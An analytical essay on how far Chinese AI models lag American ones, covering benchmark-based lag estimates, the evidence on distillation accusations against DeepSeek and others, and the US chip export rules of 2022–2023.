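where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. Epoch's index rests on the same idea, but it works with whole tests instead of single tasks and gives each test its own slope.

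The formula makes it easy to compare two models. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. If one model's odds are divided by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI rescaled ability so that every 200 points multiply the odds by three. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before it, scored 1,260:

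$$3^{(1260 - 800)/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

V4's odds of solving a given task are therefore about one-twelfth of GPT-5.5's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
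| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

The gap looks smaller in the percentages than a factor of 12. Even in hacking, scores of 71% and 32% correspond to odds that differ by a factor of about five. A test's average includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither solves, so it hides much of the difference on the tasks in between. A single ability score also doesn't show how uneven V4's results were. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then less than three months old, in all three mathematics tests and one science test, but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the tests in the first three rows.

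DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind. Its published test results implied a smaller gap, since V4 looked about level with models released two months earlier. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by a few months, largely because of the first three rows of the table, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

CAISI built PortBench, a test in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and keeps it private, so outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI also assembled the hacking test and estimated V4's score on it from a subset of the tasks. It weighted the five fields equally, which would give the three disputed tests half of the total weight across the nine tests V4 took. A different but equally reasonable choice of tests could have produced a shorter estimated lag.

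In its defence, CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked those on which V4 did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, gave all models the same tools and token budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to rule out a faulty set-up. It has also promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and its method. V4 was weak on both held-out tests, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned it to public tests, but it could also be worse at those kinds of work.

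The other objection is that CAISI has an interest in the result. It belongs to the department that administers the chip restrictions, and the US government benefits if American models appear to be well ahead. The best answer is that Epoch AI, a private research group using a different method and mix of tests, also placed V4 just below GPT-5, the model CAISI considered most similar to it.

CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a stable lag. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of notes by tomwong001 on CAISI's graph, likewise found that the lines for the two countries rise at about the same rate, with the Chinese line starting later. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* instead took CAISI's report to mean that Chinese models were losing ground.

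### Hacking as a single skill

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months in cyber, the only field it measured. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two open-weight models in the comparison, V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, are both Chinese.

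The institute first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4 did about as well as one released five months before it. The second test, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new.

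Chinese models were further behind on the long task than on the short ones, as R1 had been in METR's tests. UK AISI considers its long-task evidence weaker because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

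A more important caveat to the improvement from 2025 is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the frontier of February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever observed. GLM-5.2's result therefore doesn't show how long Chinese developers would need to match the April models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and the reaction resembled the one to R1 in January 2025. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. Fortune (2026) called K3 a "Mythos-level model" that had arrived months ahead of schedule. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that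 the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

Moonshot's own results support a narrower claim. The company published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or tool use, and none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI ran a hard mathematics test, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

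How far behind K3 was depends on the index. scaling01 first used one from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to tool use and short programming problems. By that index, the best American models had passed K3's level only 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. scaling01 also calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 from published test results, which put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch's figure of 157.3 falls between the same two American models, so it gives the same lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi noted that the preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and doubted that K3 was much better than a model of its size should be.

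The British and American institutes also tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

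In the other test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The institutes gave no lag in months for K3, and its overall hacking score rests on this one test. Still, a model that is weeks behind at making websites can evidently be much further behind at hacking, so "weeks" was a poor description of the American lead as a whole.

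### Percentages

Several widely quoted figures express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. The firm's figure fell to about 3% by October, a drop that China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) linked to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September.

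These numbers can't be converted into months, and they are hard to interpret at all. Percentages are meaningful for money or weight because those scales have a natural zero, which scales of AI ability lack. V4 scores 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on ECI, while the two models are 37% apart on CAISI's scale. Both figures are correct, but they differ mostly because the designers of each scale chose a different, arbitrary zero point.

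Scores that run from 0 to 100 have a different problem: the percentage gap shrinks as models approach the top of a test, even if the leader is improving as fast as the follower. On the mathematics tests in CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so a follower that gets most questions right will look nearly equal even if the leader is much better at harder problems. A fall in the gap from 15% to 3% is some evidence that Chinese models improved, but weak evidence of how large the remaining lead is.

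### What counts as catching up

The newest estimates of the lag in months are no closer to agreement. In September 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, put the lag between open-weight and closed models at about 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, noted that this was in line with an estimate from Epoch AI and that Mozilla campaigns for open models. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the Chinese lag was two to three months, and that it had been two to three years before DeepSeek. Epoch's series contradicts his figure for the earlier lag, since it never shows one above 14 months and Alibaba had passed GPT-4o before V3 existed.

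Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for January to May 2026 depends heavily on its definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated its index many times with randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule favors the open model. If the open model must have the higher score on the index itself, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, which the frontier takes almost seven months to gain at its usual pace of 14 points a year, so the six-month figure better describes the difference in ability.

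Epoch warns that even this estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. That would explain part of the difference between its estimate and CAISI's eight months. The figures also differ because CAISI's was for DeepSeek, while Epoch's was for the best open-weight model from any developer, which by April 2026 was not DeepSeek's.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is the highest recent figure, but it is a warning about the future, so it doesn't conflict with the lag of four or five months measured in the summer.

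### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

A lag in months and a gap in ability are related by a simple formula:

$$\text{gap} = \text{speed of the frontier} \times \text{lag}$$

Models without reasoning training had improved by about 6 ECI points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, frontier models have improved by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, a follower that stayed seven months behind would have seen its gap with the leader grow from 3.5 points to 8.2. Epoch's estimate of the average gap for open-weight models also rose slightly, from 7 points in its October 2025 study to 8 for early 2026.

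METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, illustrates the effect. scaling01 estimates that the longest horizon in software doubles about every four months. A follower eight months behind is therefore two doublings behind and can handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader can. If the frontier sped up to a doubling every two months and the lag stayed at eight months, the follower could handle tasks only a sixteenth as long. The ratio of horizons matters more than the lag in months for judging whether the leader can do things that nobody else can.

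Almost all the estimates above also look backwards, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. But the length of a lead depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two times are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the gap is 8 points, and the leader has lately gained 25 points a year while the follower gains 14. The leader passed the follower's level less than four months ago, but the follower will need almost seven months to reach the leader's. When the frontier accelerates, the usual way of measuring the lag makes the lead look shorter than it will be.

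scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 points a year if Mythos Preview is included. Anthropic's staff could use that model from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Based on the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 projected that one would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. That is more than twice the lag scaling01 found in the same analysis by looking back at past releases. The projection used a preliminary score for K3 that was almost two points below Epoch's own figure, so it may slightly overstate how long a Chinese model will take to match Mythos Preview.

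Unreleased models can distort the comparison in the same way. A LessWrong post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the lag at under two months for public models, since Kimi K2.6 scored one point higher than Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index. The post then raised the estimate to about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos in February. The first estimate is doubtful because K2.6 is four points below Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index. But the correction for unreleased models is reasonable, especially if American companies delay releases for safety or commercial reasons.

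In mid-2026, forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that level in April 2026, so a Chinese model could reach it up to 11 months later and still meet the forecast.

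## Whether the catch-up came from copying

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how followers catch up, because a leader can make its work harder to copy but can do little about a rival that invents its own methods. American officials and companies have said that Chinese developers caught up largely by distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. The public evidence for this is better for some later Chinese models than for V3 and R1.

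### Three ways to close a gap

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered how a company with a tenth of the leader's computing could keep up. The company could invent better methods than the leader's, rebuild methods that the leader has shown to work, or train on the leader's outputs. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader:

$$\text{effective gap} = \frac{\text{leader's compute}}{\text{follower's compute}} \times \frac{\text{leader's efficiency}}{\text{follower's efficiency}}$$

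Efficiency here means how much ability a company gets from a given amount of compute. If both companies become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold, but if only the follower becomes four times as efficient, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold.

Epoch doubts that invention favours the follower. A shortage of computing may push a company like DeepSeek to try risky ideas that save it, such as latent attention, but testing ideas also takes computing, and richer companies can pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch adds that OpenAI and Google developed the most important innovations, including reasoning models. That argument is weaker, since Epoch concedes that these may not have needed much computing. A better reason for doubt is that DeepSeek publishes its inventions. OpenAI can read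 how latent attention works and use it, which makes both companies more efficient.

Developers can sometimes rebuild a system quickly. After Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. The team's system scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch estimates that it took about half the compute to train. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch has heard second-hand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build one.

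Epoch still thinks rebuilding can't make up for a tenfold gap, because knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, and because a follower that learned everything on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model. The point about training time is sound, but the one about knowledge is less convincing. A leader already knows how to reach its own level, so followers have more to learn from it than it has from them. Rebuilding probably favours followers more than Epoch thinks, especially just after someone demonstrates a new kind of training.

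Epoch considers distillation the most promising route for a follower. Its "weak" guess is that training on a leader's outputs reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach that ability 25 months after the leader. A fourfold saving from distillation would cut that lag to ten months. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the same saving would cut the lag from 12 months to about five. The lags measured since 2024, mostly between four and nine months, are compatible with a large contribution from distillation, but also with none at all if the gap in compute was smaller or progress faster than assumed.

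### What distillation can and can't transfer

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. Nathan Lambert explains on Interconnects that companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for that. A rival can only train on the text that the teacher generates.

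The versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show how far this can go. Epoch describes this as training on R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek used only written text, so the results are a fairly good guide to what a rival could do with another company's answers. Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
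| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest distilled model, which can run on a phone, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it scored only about a third as high as R1 on AIME, the harder of the two. It did much worse than GPT-4o on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. Distillation can transfer a narrow skill with very little compute, but a small model can't hold much broad knowledge.

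The largest student came close to R1, but the model it was built from wasn't cheap to train. That model uses almost as many parameters per token as R1, so unless Alibaba trained it on much less text, its first stage of training cost about as much as V3's. Distillation replaced only the research behind R1's reinforcement learning and the reinforcement learning itself, which was cheap compared with the first stage.

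Epoch has only rough evidence of how much distillation helps with abilities in general. Olmo 3, an American open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed to that saving, so distillation alone saved at most that much. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Epoch treats as a distilled model, only 56% of the time. However, such models tend to be worse at recalling facts.

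Reinforcement learning also limits what a follower can copy. Lambert points out that a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. A follower can buy good examples to start from, but it still needs the chips and software to run the reinforcement learning itself.

### OpenAI's accusations

Nine days after R1's release, Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reported that OpenAI had told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence of distillation, in breach of its terms of service. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave in late 2024 through OpenAI developer accounts that Microsoft believed were linked to DeepSeek. DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* reported that OpenAI provided no proof.

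Microsoft's observation matters because DeepSeek was training V3 and developing R1 in late 2024, so data taken then could have gone into either model. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published the amount of data, the prompts or the reasons for linking the accounts to DeepSeek. Both also had something to gain from the accusation, since DeepSeek's app had just overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's store and Microsoft was OpenAI's partner. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but that evidence didn't become public either.

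OpenAI repeated the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. These claims are more specific than those of 2025, but they still rest on OpenAI's description of its own records. They concern the training of R1's successors, so they are little evidence of how DeepSeek made R1. Bloomberg also noted OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company charges for its best models and has invested billions in data centres, while DeepSeek's models don't require a monthly subscription.

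### Anthropic's count

Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The table includes a rough token count, based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

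| Company | Exchanges | Tokens (rough) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. It published one approximate example of a prompt but no records outsiders could check. Its description is still detailed enough to be credible, and Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models "strong". Helen Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

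The accusation is much less informative about DeepSeek than about the other two companies. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, and Anthropic didn't say when those took place or which model they helped to train. Lambert thought the data would have a "negligible" effect on V4, or whichever model used it, and that a small team had probably collected it without much of the company knowing.

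Lambert's judgement about V4 is probably right, but the small volume alone doesn't prove it. DeepSeek trained the Qwen models on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, which is the top of the range estimated for its exchanges with Claude. Other developers got most of the same gain in mathematics from a thousand examples. A few billion tokens could therefore teach a weak model a narrow skill. They would matter less to DeepSeek because it already had a strong reasoning model, and because it used some of the exchanges for grading and for answers that would satisfy Chinese censors.

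Anthropic also had a political interest, since it openly supports export controls. It complained that the progress of Chinese companies was "incorrectly taken as evidence that export controls are ineffective", and argued that distillation strengthens the case for the controls because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Training on the data does require them, but the company doing the training doesn't need its own chips to produce the data, because the teacher model generates its answers in American data centres. Lambert therefore describes buying a rival's outputs as a way for a company short of chips to get more computing.

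### The advisory of September 2026

The American government took up the accusations in 2026. In April, the White House warned in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese companies. In July, officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable but defended ordinary distillation as useful, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

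In the advisory, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek's campaign had helped train both V3 and R1, but the dates of the American models fit this claim badly. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted: Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several variants of GPT-4. Of these, only variants of GPT-4 existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The others could have contributed to the updates that DeepSeek released later in 2025, some of which kept the names V3 and R1, but not to the original models that caused the shock. The list also omits o1, the model that R1 matched.

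The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure for V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Buying that data would have added little. Even 10 billion tokens at o1's price of $60 per million would have cost $600,000, about a tenth of the cost of V3's final run, and GPT-4o was much cheaper. Distillation also would not change how many GPU-hours the run took. The agencies have a better argument if they mean that American companies had paid for the research behind the distilled models' answers. But that research is a development cost, and DeepSeek never claimed that its figure covered development.

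The dates are less of a problem for other companies. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. If the claim about K3 is true, some of the apparent narrowing of the gap in the summer of 2026 came from Fable 5, the model K3 was competing with.

The agencies published techniques and lists of models, but no data that would let outsiders measure how much each company gained. Some of their evidence also isn't independent. Anthropic's post had already reported that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as champions of the investigation. The US government had its own interest, because it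 restricts chip sales to China and was preparing further measures against distillation. As SecureWorld pointed out, the agencies called the Chinese government's awareness "likely" without giving direct evidence.

### The replies

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Chinese officials had responded differently in private, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. When American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

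The defence that distillation is standard is largely true. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed an open letter asking lawmakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access. The signatories had their own interests, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many developers as possible and Meta said in August that it had used distillation to train its new open-weight model. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that even large-scale distillation isn't theft of a model, because the distiller never obtains the parameters, and that fraudulent accounts are the clearer legal wrong. Whether DeepSeek broke a contract or a law is a separate question from how much it gained from distillation.

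Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found better evidence than the accusers had published, because it came from the Chinese developers themselves. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that training on the output of OpenAI's models was common in China before and after R1, but they don't show that DeepSeek did it.

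People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Toner thought it unlikely to be the primary factor. None of them offered a calculation, but a comparison between companies favours the sceptics. Anthropic detected 87 times as many exchanges with Claude from MiniMax as from DeepSeek, yet Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic counted only the traffic it caught on its own models.

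### What copying could explain about V3 and R1

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that AI models had written for use in training). It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. But it denies deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of text-prediction training, when developers often use their best data.

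That denial covers only the base model. For the later stages, DeepSeek says the data came from its own models, with R1-Zero used for R1's first stage and, according to the V3 report, the older V2.5 used for V3's examples of ordinary conversation. Outsiders can't confirm any of this without the training data. Some have compared how often models use particular words and phrases, and Epoch AI notes that the patterns suggest DeepSeek trained first on outputs from OpenAI's models and later on Gemini's. This evidence can't settle the question for V3, because training on web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers would leave similar patterns.

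Even ten billion tokens of deliberately distilled answers would be less than 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3 on text prediction, so most of what V3 knows must have come from elsewhere. Distilled answers could have had a larger effect on the short final stage of training, which shaped how V3 responds to users. But GPT-4o's answers can't account for V3's strength in mathematics, since V3 did far better than GPT-4o on AIME. If V3 learned that skill from another model, that model would have had to be a reasoning model, either DeepSeek's own or OpenAI's o1.

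OpenAI hid o1's chain of reasoning and showed users only a summary and the final answer, which limited what DeepSeek could have taken from o1 for R1. Those answers can supply solutions to problems that lack them, and the Shanghai researchers trained on them directly. But they leave out the false starts and corrections that a student model would need to see to imitate o1's way of reasoning.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects. Sokhansanj found no evidence that any distiller had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, but this produces a reconstruction, which may differ from how the model reached the answer.

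Even if OpenAI was right and DeepSeek used stolen reasoning in place of R1-Zero's solutions in R1's first stage, that would explain little of R1's ability in mathematics, because R1-Zero had done almost as well as R1 on AIME without any worked solutions. The stage in which stolen reasoning would have been most useful lowered the AIME score. Distillation could be the main explanation for R1's reasoning only if DeepSeek had misdescribed R1-Zero, but other groups have since shown that the method it described works on smaller models.

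The most valuable thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI was probably the public news that o1's approach worked. With R1, DeepSeek therefore mainly rebuilt that approach itself, helped by an algorithm it had invented earlier. V3 combined DeepSeek's own inventions with methods others had published. Distillation may have improved both models, but the public evidence so far doesn't show that either depended on it.

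### If the leader withholds its models

Followers that rebuild or distil need something from the leader, if only the knowledge that a method works. A leader that releases less may therefore keep its lead longer. The time during which it alone has an ability can be divided into three parts:

$$\text{lead} = w + m + t$$

Here $w$ is how long the leader uses a model before outsiders learn of it, $m$ is how long a follower then needs to work out the methods, and $t$ is how long the follower takes to train and release its own model.

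For R1, $m$ and $t$ together came to at most 130 days, counted from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024. The final training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than two weeks of that time in total. OpenAI was already hiding o1's method and reasoning, which delayed DeepSeek by about four months at most. Keeping o1 itself secret would have increased $w$, but each month of secrecy would probably have delayed DeepSeek by less than a month, because DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning on mathematics since early 2024 and might have found the method without knowing that it had worked for OpenAI.

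A base model like V3 has a longer $t$. DeepSeek needed almost two months for text prediction alone, and information from a leader would not have removed that step. Withholding outputs would matter most for skills that are hard to train from scratch but easy to demonstrate. Lambert thought in February 2026 that Claude's tool use was such a skill, and expected its value to distillers to fade within months as other models caught up.

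Companies have already begun to withhold more. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning to users, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. The September advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This could spoil a rival's training data, but it could also harm researchers or large customers whose use looks similar. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, argued in April that companies relying on distillation would find their abilities on weaker foundations as detection improved. If distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed, the lag should grow once these defences work.

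Secrecy is hard to maintain, however. A company loses revenue if it closes its best model to outside developers, and Lambert doubted that any leading company would do so soon. Closing a model also achieves little if a rival sells access to one that is almost as good. Methods can also leak. Toner points out that a valuable research secret may fit in a single sentence and often moves between companies when a researcher changes jobs. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In early 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

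A leader can still benefit from a model it doesn't release. It can use the model to write training data for its next one, as Lambert says frontier companies already do, and to speed up its research. Comparisons of only released models would not show the resulting lead.

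## The chips DeepSeek had and the export rules in force

Since October 2022, the United States had been trying to keep China from getting the chips to train its own leading AI models, and many people took V3 and R1 as the first result of that policy. What the two models show about the policy depends on which chips DeepSeek had and whether companies could legally sell those chips to China at the time. Companies could legally sell the chips named in DeepSeek's papers.

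### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for sending certain AI chips to China, with a presumption that officials would refuse it. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules.) A chip fell under the rule only if it crossed two thresholds at once. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 for performance:

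$$\text{score} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits in each number}$$

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for large models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials evidently set both thresholds just low enough to cover the A100. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800.

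Both quantities matter for training, because slow links leave fast chips waiting for one another's results.

The rules restricted only chips that crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the two numbers. Gregory Allen describes how it did this in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report for CSIS, a Washington think tank. American officials had assumed that designing a chip for China would take years, and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile have to use the V100, a model from 2017. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links without slowing their calculations, and sold the modified chips as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, took only minor re-engineering. It calculates as fast as the H100, but its links run at about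 half the rate, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*.

Former officials told Allen that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year ending that month, although this figure includes chips with little use in AI.

### The rule of October 2023 and the H20

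The second rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, dropped link speed as a criterion. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so the rule covered the H800 as well as the H100.

The bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop Chinese companies from simply buying more of a weaker chip. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an exporter of data-centre chips needs a full licence if the score is at least 4,800, or if the score is at least 1,600 and the density at least 5.92. Below those limits, the exporter must notify the government in advance if the score is at least 2,400 and the density at least 1.6, or if the score is at least 1,600 and the density at least 3.2.

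Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, and its density is 2.9. Both figures fall just short of the band. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

| Chip | Operations per second, 16-bit | Links to other chips | Memory | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
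| H100 | 989 trillion | 900 GB/s | 80 GB | Never legal |
| H800 | 989 trillion | About half the H100's | 80 GB | Legal until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 900 GB/s | 96 GB, faster than the H100's | Still legal in January 2025 |

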